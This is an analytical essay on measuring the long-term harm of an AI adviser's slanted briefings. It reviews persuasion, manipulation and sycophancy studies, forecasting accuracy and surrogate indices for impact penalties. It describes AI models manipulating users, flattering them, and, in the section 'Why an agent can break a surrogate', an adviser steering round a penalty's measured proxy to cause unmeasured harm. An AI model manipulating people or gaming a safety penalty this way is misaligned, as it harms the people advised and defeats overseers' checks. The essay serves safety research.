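The earliest trace of influence would be in the adviser's text. If manipulative wording reliably predicted influence, designers could penalise the wording without modelling the minister. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether it does with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

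Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then exchanged at least five messages with the language model Gemini 3 Pro. The model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For one group, it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For a second group, it had instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A comparison group instead read information cards that also favoured one side.

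In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. Compared with the cards, both versions strengthened more people's views and made more people willing to sign a petition, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. In finance, the manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing views but didn't lead significantly more people to switch sides or stake money. In health, they did lead more people to switch sides.

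Individual manipulative cues didn't predict influence consistently either. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it maligned others were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with what people then did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. Even so, a penalty that counted manipulative cues would be a poor measure of how much the model had influenced people. Akbulut and colleagues took these measurements in a single session, so the results don't show which kind of influence lasts.

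The number of factual claims predicted influence much better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions about 14 points further than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points.

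Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuaded people no better than debaters who had trained against it.

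Counting the claims in a briefing before the minister reads it would help a designer predict its influence, but wouldn't separate good influence from bad, because an honest and thorough briefing also contains many claims. Asking the minister whether he feels misled wouldn't help either. In these experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

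### How quickly the effect of one conversation fades

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again after a median of ten months. They report that the longest previous follow-up of a persuasive AI conversation was two months, in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand on reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

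Three other studies followed up sooner. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by several of the same researchers, followed up on conversations with GPT-4o after one month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested in 400 people whether a conversation with an AI could make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong, with a follow-up after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also followed people for about two weeks, but only 47 participants returned, which is too few for firm conclusions.

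| What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to accept being wrong (AI) | 14 days | 0.41 standard deviations | no detectable loss |
| Political opinions (GPT-4o) | 1 month | – | 36–42% of the first effect |
| Opinions on UK policies (AI) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Opinions on UK policies (human persuaders) | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
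| Donations to charity (AI) | about 4.5 months | 21.3 pence out of £1 | not detectable |

The effect on people's opinions doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, 40% remaining after one month would mean about 0.01% remaining after ten, but about 14% was left. The two studies used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. An inaction rollout that projected the first month's rate of fading forward would predict that almost nothing was left.

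That remainder is hard to detect. Even with 2,782 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points. No one could detect a shift of about two points in a single minister, whose opinion moves by more than that for many reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, although the result held up when they allowed for people who didn't return.

However, harm can outlast the opinion that led to it. In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Some months later, the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on whether people gave again, but the charity still had the first gift. A minister who cuts the statistics office's budget in the second week may no longer believe the slanted briefing by day 300, but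 the budget will still be smaller.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

The effect of one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of an adviser that writes every week. Ten conversations that each leave a lasting shift of 1.9 points would produce a total shift of 19 points if the shifts add up, but only 1.9 if each conversation just renews the last shift. Hackenburg and colleagues left the question of whether shifts add up for future work. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help answer it, from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with an AI once a week for four weeks.

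Trials of personal advice have followed people for about as long. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. The AI affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the views of the third. The fourth group used no AI.

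By the end, people with the affirming AI were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the AI and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group, or 0.19 standard deviations. They were also less satisfied with their social life, rating it 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent no less time with other people, and the affirming AI had no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them.

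People's preferences about whom to ask for advice changed early and stayed changed. Only their feeling that the AI understood them kept growing, even though the researchers erased the AI's memory after every conversation. If ministers respond the same way, a window of a week or two might be long enough to detect a shift towards the adviser, but three weeks of data can't show whether the shift would continue over three years.

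Other trials found less, or had designs that make their findings harder to interpret:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games for three weeks, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.
- *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Their loneliness fell slightly and so did the time they spent with others, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both. People who talked to it for longer were more emotionally dependent on it, though dependent people may simply talk for longer.
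- *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested an AI system that encouraged people to exercise for a month. They still outperformed the comparison group in the last week, but their lead hadn't grown significantly since the first.

Trust may be the effect most likely to accumulate. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent, and told it more about themselves, however the researchers had set it up. But when Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times over three weeks, the participants became less socially attracted to it and told it less. Results from older chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to current ones.

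AUP could detect this kind of growing trust, as it did with the adviser whose weekly briefings gradually replaced the ministry's own analysis. But none of these trials tested whether officials who rely on an AI lose the ability to do that analysis themselves, which would make their dependence hard to reverse.

### Traces in real conversations

Records of ordinary use show what people do with AI when no experimenter has assigned them one or told them what to discuss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers.

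The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the AI's, or lead users to act against their own values. A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

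The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and immediately regretted it.

These figures are probably too low, because the method relies on what users write in the same conversation. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief, not regret, and someone who realises the mistake a month later may never tell the AI. User ratings don't help either, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A designer who used complaints as the early trace would miss cases like the minister who is pleased with his slanted briefing.

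In the same set, potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. They also argue that small distortions compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it, because they analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy and so couldn't follow anyone from one decision to the next.

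### What a delayed measurement mixes together

Even in a study that followed people for years, the outcome would depend partly on decisions people made after the AI's act. *Decomposition and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Settings with Delayed Outcomes* (Bugni, Canay and McBride, 2023) analyses this problem for experiments in general. One of its examples is a trial in Mali that gave rice farmers free fertiliser and measured the harvest months later. Farmers who received fertiliser might also have used more water or labour in the meantime, so the larger harvest may not be due to the fertiliser alone.

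The difference between the two groups can be divided into three parts. The direct effect is what the first act does when the later actions stay the same. The indirect effect comes from the later actions that the first act prompts. The third part, selection, arises because people who take a later action may already differ from those who don't.

In the adviser's case, the first act is the slanted briefing and the later action is the ministry's budget cut. The following figures are consistent with the 2% and 12% used so far.

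| | Chance of a budget cut | Chance of abolition without a cut | Chance of abolition after a cut | Overall chance of abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 10% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Briefing | 60% | 6% | 16% | 12% |

The briefing adds five percentage points whether or not the ministry cuts the budget, so the direct effect is five points. It also makes a cut 50 percentage points more likely, and a cut raises the chance of abolition by ten points. The indirect effect is therefore

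0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

which is the other five points. An analyst who compared only ministries that had cut their budgets would find a difference of 16% − 11% = 5 points and miss half the harm. A penalty that leaves out people's own decisions, as Turner proposed in order to avoid clinginess, would miss it in much the same way.

Selection makes the comparison worse. A ministry that cuts the budget without a slanted briefing probably disliked its statisticians already. If such ministries had a 16% chance of abolition anyway, the briefing would appear to make no difference among ministries that made cuts.

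Assigning the briefing at random gives the correct total effect, but it doesn't show how much of that effect is direct and how much is indirect, because nobody assigned the budget cuts at random. The 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after several months are also a total. They include the effects of anything people read, or argued about with friends, because of the conversation. The total is the right quantity for an impact penalty, which compares everything that follows from the act with everything that would have happened otherwise.

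The total effect can even have the opposite sign to the direct effect. Suppose the briefing adds five points to the chance of abolition whatever the press does, but it leaks, which makes a newspaper campaign for the office 60 percentage points more likely. If a campaign lowers the chance of abolition by ten points, the total effect is 5 − 6 = −1 point. The briefing has turned the minister against the office but made abolition slightly less likely, so designers who took the minister's opinion as an early sign of the outcome would get the direction wrong. Bugni and colleagues connect their results to a similar problem in medical statistics, the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an early sign associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

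The analysis also leaves out any effect that one participant has on another, which matters a great deal for institutions. If a ministry that received the briefing cuts its budget and one that didn't copies the cut, the copying increases the harm but reduces the measured difference between the two groups.

### Windows of days, months and years

A look-ahead window of a few days captures most of the change in opinion that one conversation causes. If designers put the minister's beliefs into the model, the measure would therefore detect the slanted briefing's effect on them early. But this early change is a weak indicator of lasting harm, because most of it fades within months and the harm depends on whether the minister acts on it before then. The measure would also detect the same kind of change after an honest briefing that persuades him, unless it checks whether his new belief is true.

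A penalty with the initial inaction baseline can use what has happened since the act, so over a window of several months, the minister's decisions are better evidence than his opinion. After ten months, the average remaining shift in opinion was too small to detect in one person, but a budget cut is in the public record. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the cut has to be predicted on the day the adviser sends the briefing. Measured rates of fading could improve that prediction by showing how long a minister is likely to remain persuaded, but the experiments don't measure how likely an official is to act on a changed opinion.

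These studies offer almost no direct guidance for a window of years. The longest follow-up lasted about ten months, and all of them measured individuals, not institutions in which many people respond to one another's decisions. An experiment that continued until the vote would be very hard to run. By the formula used earlier for simulated futures, distinguishing a 2% chance of abolition from a 12% chance takes about 100 cases with the briefing and 100 without. Here each case would be a real ministry with its own statistics office, and researchers would have to follow the ministries for 1,000 days while keeping them from copying one another. Half of the ministries would have to receive a slanted briefing, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. By the time of the vote, the AI system that wrote the briefing would also be nearly three years old.

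## How far ahead human reactions can be predicted

A look-ahead of 1,000 days helps only if the designers' model of people is still informative that far ahead. The persuasion experiments cover shorter periods, so a penalty has to depend on forecasts.

### How errors compound in a rollout

In an inaction rollout, each simulated day is the starting point for the next. Suppose the model's probability for any event on the following day is never wrong by more than ε. One can think of ε as the chance that the simulation takes a wrong turn that day. It stays on course for H days only if it never takes one, so after H days the probability of any event may be wrong by up to

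1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

which is close to H × ε as long as that product is small.

| Largest error per day | After 9 days | After 365 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 97% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 31% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 3.6% | 9.5% |

The slanted briefing raises the chance that the statistics office is abolished from 2% to 12%. The model can be wrong about that chance both with and without the briefing, and even in the last row the two errors could add up to 19 percentage points. That is enough to make the briefing appear to reduce the chance of abolition. To rule that out, the designers would need to keep the model's daily error to about one in 20,000 or less.

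*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a bound of this kind by replacing the real world with the learned model one step at a time and adding up the changes. For the discounted rollout value that Krakovna and colleagues use, with V between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives a largest error of

ε × γ/(1 − γ)

This is 249ε when γ is 0.996 and 9,999ε when γ is 0.9999. Raising γ to give the vote 90% of its weight therefore allows 40 times as much error. According to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), error that grows in proportion to the horizon is the best achievable in general.

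These are worst cases, and many errors shrink over time. If a tenth of any discrepancy disappeared each day, the accumulated error would never exceed ten times the error added each day, however long the rollout. Errors about a minister's opinion behave a little like that, since most of the effect of one conversation fades, but an error about whether the office has closed for good persists.

*A Note on Loss Functions* also argues that when learned models fail in practice, the cause is more likely to be a bad prediction at a single step than the accumulation of small errors over many steps. The bound assumes that the model usually predicts a next state that could really have occurred. A model can score well in training without meeting this assumption, and after it predicts an unrealistic state, its next prediction starts from a situation unlike any in its data. In a simulated ministry, for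 example, the model might produce a budget letter that no real official would have written.

An individual's reaction is hard to predict even one step ahead. A study described in *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, in the magazine Revista Bula, asked 27 AI models to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, limited to likes and dislikes, the best models showed some skill, with about 65.5% accuracy after correcting for likes being more common. An impact penalty can tolerate some of these errors because it requires accurate probabilities rather than a correct guess for each person.

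The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the model. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a comparison using data from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. Models trained only to predict text predicted people's answers better than the assistants built from them, and the gap grew with each generation. The language model that writes the minister's briefings may therefore be a poor choice for simulating the minister's reaction.

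Designers can also predict a distant day directly, without first predicting the days before it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes learning a separate prediction for each distance into the future, so that no prediction depends on an earlier one. This improves the bound as long as the direct predictions get worse only slowly with distance. For the adviser, this would mean directly estimating how likely abolition is by day 1,000, as human forecasters do.

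### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

Human reactions have to be predicted both with the briefing and without it. *Superforecaster predictions of long-term impacts*, a Manifund funding proposal by the economist David Rhys Bernard, distinguishes "state" forecasts, which concern what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, which concern the difference an action makes. An impact penalty needs impact forecasts, but Bernard notes that most research on forecasting covers state forecasts.

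A forecaster can predict outcomes accurately and still miss the effect of an action. Suppose half of a large number of ministries receive the slanted briefing, and a forecaster who ignores the briefings gives every statistics office a 7% chance of abolition. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. This forecaster can expect a score of 0.0651, whereas one who knows the true chances for the two groups, 2% and 12%, can expect 0.0626. Missing the briefing's whole effect therefore raises the expected score by only 0.0025. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the related point that a low score may reflect only how rare the events are.

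A model can also forecast abolition badly and still get the difference between the two worlds exactly right. If it overstates the chance of abolition by 20 percentage points in both, the errors cancel in the subtraction.

### How well forecasters predict events

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, an early benchmark for predicting social outcomes. The organisers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

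The organisers scored the predictions by the share of variation they explained, where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. For evictions, layoffs and job training, the errors were largest for the families where the event happened, which suggests that a rare abolition would also be hard to predict.

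The task was easier than forecasting in one respect, because the teams could see the age-15 outcomes of half the families. But they worked in 2017, before current language models, and the results concern individual households, whose futures may be more or less predictable than an institution's.

AI forecasts of political and economic events have improved quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still modestly ahead of the best model,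 which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results in this comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, although one of the gaps wasn't statistically significant. Professionals still led the individual bots on a later leaderboard.

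In Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), forecasts generally improved as the event approached. Some language models beat prediction markets further from the event, but the markets were more accurate near the end because they incorporated news faster. The benchmark's shortest category covers the last three hours, and a lead over the market some time before an event is weak evidence of a lead three years before. If the models' lead did extend that far, it would suit a penalty calculated on day 0, long before there is any news about the vote.

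Much longer forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside the stated ranges as often as they should. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, quoted by himaginary (2026) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models on 136 economic series from up to 18 countries. They found that forecasts could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not 50. Even well-calibrated ranges can be far too wide to show the effect of one memo.

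### How well language models forecast effects

Experiments can directly test impact forecasts, because random assignment isolates a treatment's effect. In an early test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large behavioural study with the effects it found. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

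Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a broader test in *Nature* in July 2026, covering 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The economist Steve Bickley writes that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but that the predicted effects were about twice the real size. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. According to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz, human forecasters also overestimate effects, and the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments.

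To choose between two messages, a model only has to rank their effects correctly. A penalty also depends on the size of the predicted effects, because designers weigh the penalty against the task reward. If the model predicted every effect to be twice its true size, they could halve the penalty's weight, β, but if it overestimated only the effects of persuasion and not those of budget cuts, no single β would be right for both.

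Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models newer than GPT-4 forecast the results of economic studies from their published plans. Nearly all the studies were randomised, and their results came out only after the models' training data ended. The screened sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.098. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. A line fitted to its forecasts and the reported results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so its forecasts showed no sign of a twofold exaggeration.

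The newer models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it in 75% to 83% of cases. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

Suppose these errors carried over to the vote. With a 2% chance of abolition, one standard deviation is 14 percentage points, so the median error would be about 0.7 points. That is easily accurate enough to detect the ten points added by the briefing, but not the half point added by the first of twenty slanted notes.

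There are good reasons to doubt that these errors carry over to predicting how a minister will react to an adviser's document. Vivalt's sample contains only studies with detailed plans and results that could be matched to them. These may be the easiest studies to forecast, and she can't fully rule out that some results had leaked. A researcher's plan also specifies the treatment and who receives it, while an adviser writes a new document every day for a reader nobody has studied. The average effect on many participants can be predictable even when one minister's reaction isn't.

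Earlier models were particularly bad at predicting effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The adviser's case involves many interactions, because whether a briefing leads to abolition depends on the budget, the press and the minister's temperament.

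Language models also had trouble simulating how people's opinions relate to their actions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate 59,508 real participants in an experiment on climate attitudes in 62 countries. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those of ordinary regression models, but the errors in the estimated effects were about twice as large. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11. In one model's simulations, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with a prompt based on a psychological theory.

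A penalty using such a simulation would tend to assume that a minister who has changed his mind will act accordingly. Li and Ji also show that designers may not notice such errors. Choosing the prompt whose simulated answers best matched people's real ones increased the errors in the effects in eight of nine cases. One model's error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Li and Ji didn't test the largest current models, but their warning about validation applies to any model, because checking that a simulated ministry looks lifelike doesn't show that it responds correctly to a briefing.

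### Early measurements as a substitute

Researchers who can't wait for a long-run result often use the surrogate index, a method that Susan Athey and colleagues developed. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measurements and background characteristics. It takes two sets of data. In older records, where the long-run outcome Y is already known, researchers fit a formula μ(S, X) that predicts Y from the short-run measurements S and the background X. They then run a short experiment, measure S in both groups and calculate

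average of μ(S, X) with the act − average of μ(S, X) without it

as an estimate of the long-run effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, as random assignment ensures. The relation between S, X and Y must be the same in the old records as in the experiment. The central assumption, surrogacy, is that the act affects the outcome only through the short-run measurements, so once S and X are known, knowing whether the act took place adds nothing to the prediction of Y.

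In the earlier figures, ministries without a briefing had an 11% chance of abolition after a budget cut and 1% otherwise, and the briefing raised the chance of a cut from 10% to 60%. If the budget cut is the only short-run measurement, the index predicts abolition in 2% of cases without the briefing and 7% with it. The true figure with the briefing is 12%, because half of the effect doesn't pass through the budget. Adding the minister's opinion after a month might recover the other half. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that surrogacy becomes easier to defend as researchers include more short-run outcomes, but that it can still fail if something unmeasured affects both those outcomes and the long-run one.

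The method has worked well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on the index were, after the first month, indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which used experiments at Netflix, concludes that the benefit of running more and shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability. These companies have records of many earlier customers, but few countries have ever abolished a statistics office. Designers would have to use data from the closure of other agencies and hope that the same relation holds.

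Results for public policy are more mixed. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compares the index's estimates with the actual results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The estimates were more precise but biased downwards. A penalty with that bias would undercount slow harm, though far less than one that leaves out the vote.

An adviser also keeps writing briefings after the short experiment ends, and the index covers the effects of the first month's briefings but not of later ones. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) proposes extrapolating the dynamics instead, which brings back some of the difficulties of a rollout. People may also adapt, for instance if officials learn to distrust the adviser. For this reason, *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) argues for measuring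 effects only after the system has settled.

Designers could combine the two approaches by simulating 30 days and applying the index to the state at the end. With a daily error of 0.1%, the rollout would add at most about 3 percentage points of error in each world instead of 63, and the old records would cover the remaining 970 days.

### Why an agent can break a surrogate

The old records come from ministries where nobody was trying to keep the surrogate low. An adviser penalized for predicted budget cuts has a reason to look for routes that avoid them. Suppose it can send either the original briefing or a second one that advises the minister to leave the budget alone and draft an abolition bill straight away. Both raise the chance of abolition by ten points and please the minister equally. Under the index, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 for the first briefing and zero for the second,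 so the adviser sends the second.

The penalty itself has now caused surrogacy to fail. Among ministries that kept their budgets, those with the new briefing face a much higher risk of abolition, so knowing about the act adds to the prediction. The adviser doesn't have to understand this for it to happen, because training that tests thousands of briefings and keeps the best-scoring ones will favour whatever harm the index doesn't measure.

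The index can remain useful under moderate optimisation. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, choosing whom to target by the index worked, whereas choosing by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. But a company choosing among a few offers has far fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the index than an agent that can write any text. More measurements would remove some of the agent's ways to exploit flaws, and designers could refit the index when new ones appeared, but each refit would have to wait about three years for the outcomes.

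### What would decide between them

Vivalt's results are the best argument for forecasting the vote on day 0, because they concern differences and come from current models. A direct forecast also leaves the adviser no fixed set of early measurements to avoid, though the adviser could still exploit the forecaster's mistakes. The same results give little support to long day-by-day rollouts, in which errors compound and, if Li and Ji's findings hold for larger models, the simulated link between opinion and action is false. The strongest evidence for early proxies is the match with 18 months of revenue, but in that case records were plentiful and no agent was searching for gaps to exploit.

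Nobody in these studies forecast how an institution would respond over several years to advice from an agent under a penalty. Bernard's proposal could provide a quick test of part of such forecasting. He planned to pay 30 superforecasters to predict the five- to ten-year results of seven randomised trials that had published only early results, typically from the second year. Because the trials were already under way, the later results would arrive within months. The same trials could be used to compare language models, step-by-step simulations and surrogate indices.

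A fuller test would randomise the advice. Researchers could send briefings on some reform to half of a large group of town councils, keeping the briefings honest to avoid the ethical problem of misleading anyone. Detecting a rise in adoption from 10% to 20% would require about 200 towns in each half, according to the earlier formula. Before sending any briefings, the researchers would register two forecasts of the difference in adoption between the halves after three years, one made directly and one from a day-by-day simulation. After a month, they would register an estimate from the surrogate index. In a further group of towns, an AI system would write equally honest briefings while being rewarded for keeping the index's estimate low. If the index predicted adoption well in the ordinary towns but badly in these, it would be useful for studying advice but unsafe to use as a penalty.
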